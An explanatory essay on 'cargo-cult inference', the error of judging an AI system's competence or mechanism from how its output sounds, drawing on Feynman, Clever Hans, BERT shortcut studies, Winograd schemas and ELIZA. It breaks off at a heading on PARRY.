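# Cargo-cult reasoning about AI: mistaking how a system sounds for what it can do

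## The inference from resemblance to function

In cargo-cult reasoning about artificial intelligence, an observer notices that a system's output looks like competent work and wrongly concludes from this alone that the system is competent, or that it followed the process that normally produces such work. For example, a chatbot gives medical advice in the tone of a physician, and its user assumes that it knows medicine. Or a program prints "wait, let me check that" before its answer, and the reader assumes that some checking took place. Either assumption may be true, but the resemblance is not enough to justify it.

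This problem became practical as language models spread. These are neural networks that learn to predict text from a very large amount of human writing, and they are usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. They can sound competent about nearly everything, and people have to decide when to rely on them. People can trust a system too much because it sounds competent, but they can also wrongly dismiss one that works because they think it merely imitates.

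### Three claims in one

Someone who says that a system for answering questions about drug interactions "understands pharmacology" might mean one of three things. The first is that its answers read like a pharmacist's. This is a claim about surface behaviour, which an observer can see or read without testing or opening the system. The second is that it gets the interactions right, including for unfamiliar pairs of drugs. This is a claim about function, which covers whatever the system reliably gets done, even in cases unlike those already seen. The third is that it gets them right the way a pharmacist does, by working from what each drug does in the body. This is a claim about mechanism, the internal process that produces the output. The same words can express all three claims, which is partly why people move from one to another without noticing. Cargo-cult inference means inferring function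 or mechanism from surface behaviour alone.

A system can sound fully competent at a task it cannot do. *Cargo Cult AI* (Levine, 2023) reports ChatGPT's January 2023 answer to a question about anticoagulants, drugs that hinder clotting, for patients with giant hemangiomas, which are growths of blood vessels. The answer said a doctor might recommend the drugs to reduce the risk of bleeding. According to Levine, this contradicts all clinical indications and could kill a patient. When asked for references, ChatGPT gave three bogus ones whose titles faultlessly imitated those of medical papers, in the style of "a case report and review of the literature".

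A system can pass a real test and still lack the function. Levine also describes a neural network that learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but performed markedly worse on images from other hospitals. It had picked up on incidental features of the images, including a metal token that staff placed on the patient before the X-ray. A cue like this is a shortcut, which lets a system answer correctly on a given test without the ability the test was meant to measure.

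Inferring a system's mechanism from its output is harder still. In 1966 the mathematician Mark Kac asked whether one can hear the shape of a drum, that is, whether the frequencies a drumhead produces determine its shape. In the 1990s mathematicians proved that they do not, since drumheads of different shapes can produce exactly the same frequencies. Levine uses this result to criticize AI systems that learn from data alone, but it applies at least as well to people who judge AI systems from their output. If two drums produce the same frequencies, a longer recording will not tell them apart, and the listener has to look at the drums or do something to them.

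### The runway and the islanders

The name comes from *Cargo Cult Science* (Feynman, 1974), the physicist Richard Feynman's commencement address at the California Institute of Technology. He described people in the South Seas who had seen aircraft land with goods during the war and wanted them to come back. They laid out something like a runway, lit fires along its sides, and put a man in a wooden hut with pieces of wood on his head for headphones and bars of bamboo for antennas. "The form is perfect," Feynman said, but no airplanes landed. He was criticizing studies in education and psychology that, in his view, followed all the outward conventions of science but produced nothing that worked.

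Feynman said these studies lacked scientific integrity. He thought researchers should report everything that might make their result invalid, including rival explanations and how they ruled them out. His example of such care was an experiment on rats in a corridor. He also said a finished theory should correctly explain something beyond the facts that suggested it. This last requirement is close to the distinction between surface behaviour and function, because anyone can match the cases they have already seen.

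The image is poor history. Shirriff (2025), in *It's time to abandon the cargo cult metaphor*, examined colonial reports, anthropological papers and old newspapers, and found movements that looked very little like Feynman's. The earliest accounts date from 1919, two decades before the Second World War. Villagers in Papua said that their ancestors' spirits had appeared and told them that the white traders' flour, rice and tobacco belonged to the people of New Guinea. A large ship would bring back the dead with cargo, and the whites would have to leave. In 1937 a prophet named Mambu taught that the ancestors were making tools and cloth inside a volcano for their descendants and that the whites were stealing the shipments. The colonial government exiled him and imprisoned him for six months.

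Cargo cults were religious movements that also made a political demand, among people who had lost land to planters and whose employers could legally flog them until 1919. The movements drew heavily on Christianity. The bamboo radio did exist. In 1943 a patrol found a "wireless house" 42 feet across, with a rope aerial between two poles. Its builders said it would receive word of the return of Jesus, who would provide weapons to overthrow white rule. Ships featured in such beliefs much more often than aircraft.

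The source of the runway and the wooden headphones is less certain. Shirriff suspects *Mondo Cane*, a sensational 1962 documentary that ends with islanders waiting beside a bamboo aeroplane on a mountaintop. Many people believe the film's makers staged parts of it. A Los Angeles cinema 11 miles from the campus showed it two months before Feynman spoke. Shirriff admits that he cannot prove Feynman saw it, and he names a 1974 book with a similar scene as another possible source. The popular picture is therefore partly an invention, and some of the photographs used to illustrate it have nothing to do with cargo cults. A straw aeroplane that appears in many articles on the subject comes from a Japanese straw festival, and an "antenna" is a British farmer's straw replica of a radio telescope. Shirriff notes the irony that people writing against copying without understanding copied these pictures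 without understanding what they showed.

A footnote in Shirriff's account describes an airstrip that the Miyanmin people of New Guinea cleared from the forest with hand tools in 1966. A patrol discovered it and found it usable, and Baptist missionaries then landed there every month with medicine and goods for a store. According to Shirriff's source, only the airstrip's success kept this from counting as a cargo cult. A visitor who knew Feynman's story and watched the men at work would have been wrongly certain that this was a cargo cult.

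Shirriff wants writers to drop the metaphor for three reasons. The usual description of cargo cults is false, and some anthropologists go further and doubt that the movements have enough in common to form a category. The description also turns decades of colonial mistreatment into a funny anecdote about natives who misunderstood. Finally, people apply the phrase to anything they dislike, in senses that contradict each other. Cargo-cult science in Feynman's sense cannot work, while "cargo-cult programming" means code that works although the programmer who copied it doesn't know why. This contradiction is relevant to AI because such code has the function and lacks only the mechanism people expected behind it. Using the same insult for both cases hides the most important difference between them, which is whether the thing works.

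His case against the picture is strong. But the error does not depend on the picture, and readers need a name for it that they can connect with the existing debate, where this one is common. From here on, "cargo-cult inference" means a mistake in an observer's reasoning. It does not describe AI systems or Melanesians, whose expectations about ships and ancestors rested on quite different beliefs.

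### Who is doing the imitating

The last restriction goes against common usage, since many writers call the model itself the cargo cult. Levine wrote in response to speculation that GPT-4 might be an early form of artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any general task a human can. She borrows Feynman's phrase to argue that language models are "missing something essential", the rigour of scientific inquiry. A network trained on Tycho Brahe's astronomical tables, she argues, could predict where the known planets will appear from Earth, but it would not carry over to other planetary systems as Kepler's laws do, and it would never reach Newton's theory by asking why planets move. Levine also applies the term to people. She warns that they may take a network's correlations for causes, and that society could then see "an explosion of new human cargo cults".

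In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) applies the term to both chatbots and their users. A chatbot that writes "I love you" reproduces the words without the consciousness, intention or care that gives them meaning between people. Users behave like the islanders when they type "please" in the hope of better answers or blame a system's failures on its moods. She also retells the wartime story, with its control towers and wooden headphones, as established history, a year after Shirriff's article.

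Saying that an observer has made a cargo-cult inference criticises an argument, and the criticism holds whatever the system turns out to be able to do. Calling the model itself a cargo cult asserts that it lacks a function or a mechanism, which needs evidence just as much as the claim that it has one. It is also unclear whether any result could refute the charge of "mere imitation". Levine does give reasons for her claim, such as that a network's predictions hold only for the kinds of situation covered in its training. But her reasons concern the systems of early 2023, and she allows that a large enough network might one day mimic most of what the human brain can do. Anyone who repeats her list of limits about a later model without testing that model is judging it by its resemblance to earlier ones.

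### Levers, birds and neural networks

In *Detached Lever Fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2008), who writes on AI and its risks, uses a half-remembered television plot to explain why people find the inference so natural. The crew of a spaceship captures an alien vessel that can dematerialise. The captain pries a lever off its bridge and carries it home, after which his own ship can dematerialise too. Yudkowsky saw the same mistake in programs that stored "knowledge" as lines such as "apple is-a fruit". When one person writes "apple" to another, the word activates a vast amount of machinery in the reader's brain for recognising, handling and tasting apples. Typing the word into a database without that machinery has no such effect, just as a real lever would do nothing once detached from the mechanism it controlled.

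He argues that people make this mistake because they can see the lever but not the machinery, and because the lever varies while the machinery stays constant. They notice the word "apple" because they hear it only on some occasions. They overlook the ability to recognise apples because the people around them always have it. He applies the point to the proposal that one could make an AI kind by giving it loving parents. Affection brings out kindness in a human child because evolution built that conditional response into children, and a conditional response takes more machinery than an unconditional one. He suggests that sending a lizard to college would show how much depends on what is already inside the student.

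In other essays of the same year, Yudkowsky argued more generally that two things that share one property need not share another. Early inventors gave their machines flapping wings because birds flap, and the machines stayed on the ground. A working aeroplane would fly just as well if no bird had ever lived. He recommended setting the comparison aside and explaining how the thing works inside. His favourite target was the artificial neural network. Enthusiasts pointed out that it was parallel and densely connected, like the brain, and expected intelligence to follow. He saw no reason to expect this unless the network resembled a human brain as closely as human brains resemble one another.

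Neural networks then became the basis of nearly everything that now impresses people about AI, and critics have gone back to those essays. They point out that the condition about close resemblance is too strong, because aeroplanes fly even though they are much less like birds than birds are like each other. They also object to the suggestion that nobody would get far without a proper theory of intelligence. The Montgolfier brothers' balloons flew even though the brothers believed that smoke, rather than heat, lifted them. Even the Wright brothers weaken his case somewhat, since the critics say that the brothers copied their method of control, warping the wings, directly from birds.

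Defenders answer that Yudkowsky was attacking an argument for neural networks and never claimed that networks could not work. One can believe a conclusion and still think most people believe it for bad reasons. He mentioned networks that did useful things, and much of his complaint was that powerful networks would be unsafe because they were opaque. Defenders also think later events support him, because modern language models got their abilities from training on prediction over huge amounts of data, in architectures that took years to find, and not from a vague likeness to the brain. Critics still take his remark that networks had been failing for thirty years as a sign that he expected them to go on failing, although he added that nothing followed from this fact alone.

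The defenders seem right about the logic and the critics about the tone. "It resembles a brain, so it will think" was a bad argument in 2008 and still is. But an essay that says nothing happens when somebody builds such a network, and asks why anything should, does more than point out the bad argument. It invites the reader to expect failure, and so risks making the cargo-cult inference in reverse, because a bad argument for success is not evidence of failure.

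Some of the earliest replies to the essays made the milder objection that things that resemble each other on the surface often resemble each other underneath, so a similarity is some evidence and shouldn't be ignored. Yudkowsky conceded that analogy sometimes works. People still dispute how much a similarity should count, but that can be calculated.

### What fluency is worth

The standard way to weigh a piece of evidence is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

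posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express how probable the observer thought a hypothesis was before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds express how probable the observer should think it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence by how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose an observer gives a system a 10% chance of being competent at some job, and that 95% of competent speakers are fluent. The observer then finds that the system is fluent. How much this should change the observer's estimate depends on the proportion of incompetent speakers who are also fluent, which people tend to leave out.

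If only 5% of incompetent systems are fluent, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. The odds that a fluent system is competent then rise from 1:9 to 19:9, a probability of about 68%. Out of 1,000 systems, 95 of the 100 competent ones are fluent, as are 45 of the 900 incompetent ones, so 95 of the 140 fluent systems can do the job.

If 90% of the incompetent systems are fluent instead, the likelihood ratio drops to 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Of the fluent systems, 810 cannot do the job and 95 can, so reading the same well-written paragraph raises the observer's estimated chance that the system is competent only from 10% to about 10.5%.

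Among people, something like the low figure is often reasonable. A person who talks easily about drug interactions has usually picked up the vocabulary while learning the subject, and a bluffer tends to stumble after a few questions. The vocabulary comes with the knowledge, as the word comes with the machinery in Yudkowsky's account of the lever, so listeners get used to treating one as a sign of the other. Training on human text breaks that connection. The training aims directly at matching the text, and a model can acquire the vocabulary, tone and layout of expert writing in fields where it often gets the facts wrong, as the invented references on hemangiomas show. The rate of fluency among the incompetent rises towards the rate among the competent, and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

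The likelihood ratio does not fall below 1 for that reason. For fluency to count against a system, incompetent systems would have to be fluent more often than competent ones, and nothing about learning from text implies this. Such learning may well produce competence, because a network that can do arithmetic will predict the last line of a worked sum better than one that cannot. Someone who argues that a model learned only to sound right, and therefore cannot be right, treats an observation worth nearly nothing as evidence of incompetence. A lack of fluency would still be some evidence of incompetence. On the second set of numbers, 5% of competent systems and 10% of incompetent ones are not fluent, so a garbled answer halves the odds of competence and lowers its initial probability from 10% to about 5%.

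To learn more, the observer needs a test that competent systems pass more often than incompetent ones. Suppose 90% of competent systems pass it and 10% of incompetent ones do, a likelihood ratio of 9. If the probability of competence was 10.5% after the observer accounted for fluency, a pass raises it to about 51%. The result is still close to even because competence was improbable before the test.

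Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the test does not also reward fluency. If examiners give marks for answers that read well, fluent but incompetent systems will pass far more than 10% of the time, and the true ratio will be well below 9. Shortcuts have the same effect. For example, metal tokens left in the X-rays raise the pass rate of systems that cannot recognise pneumonia.

The 51% is the probability that the system can do the job. Working out how it does the job requires a separate calculation with different hypotheses. Suppose that a system that reasons as a pharmacist does would pass the test 90% of the time, and that a system that reaches equally good answers by a quite different process would also pass 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio between the two is exactly 1, so a pass doesn't help us tell which process the system uses. Only an observation that is more probable under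 one process than the other can do that, and finding one usually means choosing unusual inputs or examining the system's internal workings.

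## Clever Hans and the language models tested in his name

In the summer of 1904, a horse in Berlin named Hans was answering arithmetic questions. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, showed him to visitors in a courtyard every day for free. Hans tapped out numbers with his right forefoot and nodded or shook his head for yes and no. When someone asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine and then ten. He gave the factors of 28, told the time from a watch, used a numbered table of letters to spell the German word for parasol, and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14.

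*Clever Hans* (1911), by Oskar Pfungst, the psychologist who explained the horse's behaviour, gives the fullest account. The case for Hans's intelligence was better than it sounds. His owner, von Osten, had taught him for four years with wooden pins, a counting frame and charts, much as a schoolteacher would. Hans also answered strangers while von Osten was away. One of them, the zoologist Carl Georg Schillings, arrived a sceptic but was convinced once he got correct answers himself.

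Hans tended to fail when the questioner did not know the answer. This observation would later settle the case, but his supporters attributed the failures to the horse's character. They said the sensitive animal noticed the questioner's ignorance, lost respect for him and played pranks.

Many sceptics did no better. They were right to doubt that Hans could calculate, but they alleged fraud without good evidence, and several were certain they knew the signal. One said that von Osten signalled with his slouch hat and that Schillings wore one for the same reason, although Schillings usually worked bareheaded or in a cap.

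### Thirteen men looking for a trick

In September 1904 thirteen men met to find out whether anyone was signalling to the horse on purpose. They included a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and Carl Stumpf, who headed the Psychological Institute at the University of Berlin. One man watched von Osten's head, another his eyes, and others his right and left hands, but they saw no signals. Then they hid him behind another questioner, back to back, and Hans still made very few mistakes.

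Their report ruled out tricks and also unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". It recommended a proper scientific investigation. Many newspaper readers took the report to mean that a scientific commission had certified a thinking horse, though its members had never claimed this.

Hiding von Osten could not have exposed the real cause, because the man who took his place also knew the answers. The commission also tried something closer to the right test. Schillings gave Hans a number and left, and von Osten, who had not heard it, came in and asked the horse to do a calculation with it. In five attempts Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the answer. The commission found this surprising enough to count in his favour and attributed the errors to a muddled instruction. Pfungst later suggested that the horse was responding to members of the audience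 who were still thinking of the number.

Stumpf later admitted that he had not expected to find visible movements. He could not believe a horse would see something a circus manager had missed.

### Ignorant questioners and large blinders

In an ordinary demonstration, the questioner knew the answer and stood where Hans could see him. Under these conditions, a horse that could calculate and a horse that could pick up cues from the questioner would both be right nearly every time, so thousands of spectators could watch for months without learning which of the two Hans was doing.

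Pfungst worked with Stumpf in October and November 1904, in a tent in the courtyard, and looked for conditions under which the two explanations would predict different results. He began by keeping the answer from everyone present. For numerals, he showed Hans cards that no person could see. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. He alternated these trials with ordinary ones so that nobody could blame Hans's failures on fatigue or mood.

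| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral | 98% right (42 trials) | 8% right (49 trials) |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Suppose a horse that can read numerals is right 98% of the time whoever is asking, and a horse that depends on the questioner is right 8% of the time when the questioner doesn't know the answer. Hans gave about 45 wrong answers to questioners who didn't know the answer, and each one is 0.92 / 0.02 = 46 times more probable if the horse depends on the questioner than if it can read numerals.

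So Hans needed something from the questioner, and Pfungst next had to find out which of the horse's senses picked it up. He fitted Hans with large blinders and stood to one side, where the horse could hear him but not see him. Hans got 6% right in the 35 trials where he certainly could not see the questioner. He fought to turn his head, and in 56 other trials he saw the questioner and got 89% right. He wore the blinders in both sets of trials, so the blinders themselves had not upset him.

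Smaller blinders had given a much less clear result. In 39 of 108 trials with them, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and in these doubtful trials the horse was right 72% of the time. Counting them as trials without sight, as von Osten did, would have made Hans seem able to answer correctly about 50% of the time without seeing, when he may have been peeking.

### The cue

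Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner bent forward a little to look at the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Nobody made these movements on purpose. Pfungst had also been getting correct answers from Hans, and he discovered his own head movement only after he had seen von Osten's.

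Pfungst then gave the signals deliberately. If he stood upright, Hans did nothing, whatever the question. If he lowered his head, Hans started tapping even without a question. When Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent until the 20th tap, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent until the 14th tap, Hans tapped 14. These wrong answers are stronger evidence than the failures with blinders, because a horse may fail for many reasons, but only the proposed cue predicts these particular numbers.

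The same cue explained much of Hans's apparent intelligence. He tapped faster for large numbers because von Osten bent further forward for them, and the horse sped up with a deeper bend. Spectators thought he wanted to finish a long job sooner. Sometimes Hans began an extra tap and drew his foot back in mid-air, as if he had noticed his own mistake. This happened when the head jerk came a fraction of a second late.

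Pfungst also tested whether the movement was common beyond the few men in the courtyard. At the Psychological Institute he took the horse's place, asking 25 people to concentrate on a number while he tapped with his right hand and stopped when he saw the signal. All but two made the movement, which was usually smaller than a millimetre, and hardly any knew they had moved. With good subjects he could tell whether they had thought of 12 as five, five and two or as two, five and five.

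The observers were right that Hans had a remarkable ability, but they misidentified it. He saw small movements better than most people do, and he attended to them closely enough to satisfy dozens of questioners. Von Osten had rewarded correct answers with bread and carrots without specifying how Hans should reach them, so Hans could earn the food by watching for these movements.

Stumpf concluded that, since four years of excellent teaching had produced no trace of conceptual thought in Hans, the old philosophers were probably right to deny it to animals up to and including the hoofed ones. Pfungst was more careful, pointing out that Hans was a domestic animal and that horses kept alone in dark stalls might be poor examples of what horses can do. His caution seems justified, because the tests showed how one horse answered questions but not what he or any other horse might learn under better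 conditions.

When Hans failed the first tests with blinders, von Osten was furious with him, but the next day he believed in the horse as firmly as before. He later forbade further experiments. Hans went on performing, and the crowds still could not see the cues he was responding to, even though they now knew what to look for.

### Rats on a sounding floor

In the address that gave cargo-cult science its name, Feynman also described an experiment he admired. He said that in 1937 a man named Young built a long corridor with doors along both sides. Young wanted rats to learn to go to the third door along from wherever he let them in, but they went straight back to the door where they had last found food. He painted the doors so that they looked and felt alike, but the rats could still tell them apart. He used chemicals to change the smell, then covered the corridor so that the rats could not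 steer by the lights and the room. He eventually realised that they knew their position from the sound of the floor, so he laid the corridor in sand. The rats finally had to learn the rule about the third door.

Pfungst had one main cue to find, while Young's rats had several and could fall back on another when he removed one. If performance collapses when a cue is removed, and the change has not made the task harder in some other way, the animal was probably using that cue. If performance holds up, the animal may have the ability, or it may be using another cue that nobody has thought of. The rats' performance held up after each of Young's first three improvements, and an experimenter who stopped after any of them would have credited the rats with something they were not doing.

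Feynman complained that later researchers ignored the rat-maze work, and for years nobody could find it. The essay *Feynman’s Maze-Running Story* describes a search through the publications of the animal psychologist Paul Thomas Young that found no match. In 2023 a reader came across a 1935 textbook which described how Quin Curtis, a graduate student, had covered a concrete floor with an inch and a half of sand and made his rats much worse at running a maze. Curtis was part of John Shepard's long research programme on "floor cues" at the University of Michigan.

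The essay concludes that Curtis was probably Feynman's Mr Young. Some doubt remains because the name is wrong, the date is slightly off, and Curtis's first thesis on the subject was not available to check. Feynman could have picked the story up from the textbook, from psychologists at Cornell, or on a visit to Michigan in the late 1940s.

The neglect was real, but its cause was more mundane than Feynman suggested. Shepard was a perfectionist who published little besides a one-page paper in 1929. When he submitted a long account in 1959, the editor rejected it, saying that people had long known about floor cues. The essay found hardly anyone who had tested for them since. It also relays a more recent case from an Oxford laboratory, where rats seemed to tell colours apart surprisingly well until the researchers realised that the rats were smelling the paint.

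### Sentences that share their words

A language model in training is in some ways in Hans's position, because it gets credit for correct answers however it finds them. In 2019 two groups of researchers applied the method of the blinders to BERT, a language model Google had released the year before, which at the time had the top scores on many tests of language understanding.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied a task in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. Take this pair:

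- The judge was paid by the actor.
- The actor paid the judge.

The first sentence does imply the second. A reader can work this out from who paid whom, but can also get it right with a much cruder rule, which is to say yes whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. The two methods disagree about the next pair:

- The actor was paid by the judge.
- The actor paid the judge.

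The words still overlap, so the crude rule still gives yes. The correct answer is no.

McCoy and colleagues had reason to expect models to pick up this rule. In MNLI, the standard collection of nearly 400,000 sentence pairs used for training, they counted 2,158 examples that supported it and only 261 that contradicted it. They built a test of 30,000 pairs, called HANS, to detect reliance on this rule and two narrower versions of it. The rules give the right answer for only half the pairs. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that made sense in either order, so that a model could not succeed merely by recognizing implausible sentences such as "the book read the student."

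BERT scored 84% on the standard MNLI test. It and three older models were almost always right on the HANS pairs where the rules work, but most of their scores were below 10% on the pairs where the rules fail, even though random guessing would score 50%. BERT did better than the others on some kinds of sentence, reaching 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". But it scored 0% when the two sentences swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

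A score that far below chance is more informative than one near chance, which a model would get by guessing if it couldn't interpret the sentences. These models gave the specific wrong answer that the crude rule predicts, as Hans did when Pfungst stayed bent until 14. People also found the new test harder than the old one. Online workers scored 76% on it and linguists scored 97%. But the online workers did about equally well on both halves, which suggests they were making ordinary mistakes rather than following the rule.

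McCoy and colleagues thought BERT could probably represent who did what to whom despite its poor results on HANS, because other work had shown it handling grammatical subjects well. They retrained it with 30,000 extra examples of the HANS type, equal to about 8% of the original training set, and it then did very well on HANS. Some of the improvement carried over to kinds of sentence they had held back from the retraining, and to a separate set of comparisons about cats and dogs. But when they held back the passive sentences where the answer was yes, BERT got all of them wrong, probably because it had seen passives only with the answer no and had learned that pattern as a new shortcut.

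### The word "not"

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) investigated a suspiciously good result. BERT's best run scored 77% on a test of reasoning about arguments, while people without training averaged about 80%. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it, and two possible assumptions, and the system must pick the assumption that connects the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct assumption is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the incorrect one is that they all do.

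Seeing why this is right requires some knowledge of monopolies, search engines and consumer choice. Nobody had given BERT this knowledge for the task, and it had only 1,210 examples to learn from. Niven and Kao therefore looked for cues in the wording. In 64% of the items across the dataset, exactly one of the two assumptions contained the word "not", and picking that one was right 61% of the time. In the test portion, this was right only 52% of the time, so the word cannot by itself explain BERT's 77% score. But they found other words that also hinted at the right answer, and BERT seemed to combine such hints better than simpler models did.

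Next, Niven and Kao deleted the claim and the reason, leaving only the two assumptions. This is like asking Hans for a sum without telling him the numbers. BERT's best run still scored 71%. Restoring only the reason raised the score by four points, and restoring only the claim raised it by two. Niven and Kao add both gains to the 71% to reach 77%, but that sum is suggestive at most, since gains from separate best runs need not add up.

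Their second test is much more convincing. They added a reversed version of every item. In the Google item, the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the reason stays the same, and the right and wrong assumptions switch places. Any rule that looks only at the assumptions gets one version right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%. BERT's best run on the balanced test scored 53%, and its average was 50%.

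Niven and Kao concluded that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". This is a fair description of the models they trained, whose original scores were not good evidence of comprehension. But it may not hold for what BERT could have learned from better training data. Balancing the test stopped one kind of shortcut from working, and the same model might have learned something else if that shortcut had not worked in training either.

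### Passing the old tests

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque had already proposed a test made entirely of such twins, the Winograd schemas, named after an example by Terry Winograd. In one, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the system has to say what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Since the two versions share nearly all their words, Levesque expected that a system would need some knowledge of trophies and suitcases to get both right. In a 2016 competition the best program scored 58%, barely better than guessing. By 2019 a retrained successor to BERT scored about 90% on the standard set.

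Despite their design, some of the schemas had turned out to be solvable by word association. In one, lions eat zebras because "they" are predators, and a system can choose "lions" because "predators" appears near that word more often than near "zebras". The researchers who reached 90% had also built a much larger set, WinoGrande, and filtered it to remove associations of this kind. On that set the best models of 2019 scored at most 79%, against 94% for people. OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023.

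The large models of 2026 have little trouble with sentences like these, and their developers have moved on to much harder tests. A high score on the original items is now weak evidence, because the items and their answers have been public for years and a model may have been trained on them. New items with different people, verbs and objects are a better check. The crude overlap rule would still get nearly all the misleading pairs wrong, so a model that gets them right is not relying on that rule. It could still be relying on a cue that nobody has looked for, as models have also done in visual puzzles. Finding out would take more experiments that rule out possible cues one at a time, as Young did with the paint and the sand.

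## ELIZA and PARRY: understanding read into a script

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that could hold a typed conversation in English. Unlike Pfungst, who had to discover what produced Hans's answers, Weizenbaum already knew what produced ELIZA's, and he published the rules in *ELIZA* (1966). He wrote that programs often dazzle observers, but that once somebody explains how a program works, the observer thinks "I could have written that" and stops calling it intelligent. He wanted his paper to have this effect on readers who admired ELIZA.

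### How ELIZA made a reply

In the paper's sample conversation, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", and ELIZA replies "Your boyfriend made you come here".

To produce its reply, ELIZA read the line from left to right and looked up each word in a dictionary of keywords. Weizenbaum's largest dictionary at that point held about 50. ELIZA reached the comma without finding a keyword, so it discarded the "Well" before it. Then it found the keyword "my". It also swapped pronouns as it read, turning "my" into "your" and "me" into "you", which left "your boyfriend made you come here".

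Next it applied the decomposition pattern (0 YOUR 0), which splits a sentence around the words it matches. Each 0 stands for any number of words, including none. This gave three parts: nothing, "your", and "boyfriend made you come here". Finally, the reassembly rule (YOUR 3) built the reply from the word "your" followed by the third part. Another rule for the same pattern would have put "why do you say" in front.

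If a sentence contained several keywords, ELIZA chose its reply using the highest-ranked one. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" above "I" because he thought that people who say "everybody" usually have someone specific in mind. The program could therefore answer "I know everybody laughed at me" with "Who in particular are you thinking of". If it found no keyword, it used a stock remark or returned to an earlier sentence it had stored.

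This last trick produced the most impressive moment in the sample conversation. The user says that her father is afraid of everybody and, when prompted for what else comes to mind, types "Bullies". ELIZA responds with a question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. A therapist who asked this would have seen a possible connection between the bullies and the boyfriend, but ELIZA used the stored sentence about the boyfriend because it found no keyword in "Bullies".

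Weizenbaum compared ELIZA to a foreigner who catches only the words "I am" in "I am very unhappy these days" and, to seem interested, asks "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The question works whatever the other words mean, and ELIZA's steps never used the meaning of "unhappy". This is a better reason to deny that ELIZA understood English than the feeling that one could have written the program oneself, because any program, even one that did understand English, becomes a series of simple steps once it is explained.

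### Running the original program

For decades hardly anyone could check these claims against the original code. Most people who tried ELIZA used copies that other programmers had written in Lisp and BASIC. In 2021 Jeff Shrager, who had written the BASIC copy, and the archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of an original version among Weizenbaum's papers. Lane, Hay and colleagues got it running in December 2024 on an emulated IBM 7094, the type of computer Weizenbaum had used, and describe how in *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025).

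The team had to write some missing functions and correct a one-character error, but they did not change the core of the program. Using the script from the 1966 paper, the program reproduced the sample conversation except in two places. It replied "= DIT" to "You are like my father in some ways", and the team had to change "I'm depressed" to "I am depressed" to avoid gibberish. Both problems arose because this version lacked a kind of rule that the published one had. The restoration is still good evidence that simple rules could produce the conversation without hidden help.

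It also shows how easily the rules go wrong. The program crashes on "you are 999 today" because it treats the number as an address in memory. When Lane and colleagues typed "your spoon is too big" several times, it worked through its list of templates and printed "What about your own spoon is too big" and then "Are you worried about someone elses spoon is too big". These templates sound thoughtful when only a noun follows "your", as in "your spoon", but a few extra words show that the program doesn't understand its questions.

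### The secretary who asked for privacy

Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the manner of a psychotherapist because patients accept a therapist who seems to know nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a purpose in asking and credits him with knowledge, insight and reasoning. Weizenbaum wrote that with ELIZA, the user supplied all of these.

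ELIZA's best-known user is Weizenbaum's secretary. In *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), David Berry of the Eliza Archaeology project compares the accounts of what she did. Weizenbaum wrote in 1967 that she had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew she was talking to a machine. She asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. He told much the same story in a 1976 book.

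Both accounts are Weizenbaum's own, and Berry has not been able to identify her. Later writers often confuse her with the "young lady" in the sample conversation, who may have been a different person or a composite of several users. The archive holds several versions of that conversation, some of which Weizenbaum edited by hand. In one from March 1965, the user wants to get along with her father and never mentions her mother. In a popular story, the secretary was outraged to learn that Weizenbaum could read the logs, but neither of his accounts of her request includes this.

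Weizenbaum concluded that even a very short exposure to a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The secretary's request is weak evidence for this. She knew what the program was, and her request suggests that she was typing something personal. But people often want privacy when they write about their feelings, even in a diary, so we can't tell from her request whether she thought ELIZA understood what she typed. Weizenbaum also reported that other people quickly became emotionally involved and treated the program as a person, which is better evidence, though it is only his impression.

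He took a milder view in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), arguing that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation, and that neither people nor machines ever understand anything absolutely. By this standard ELIZA had a narrow function, since it could keep a willing person talking about themselves.

People now call the wider tendency the ELIZA effect, and it is cargo-cult inference applied to conversation. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, define it as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify.

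### PARRY and the psychiatrists

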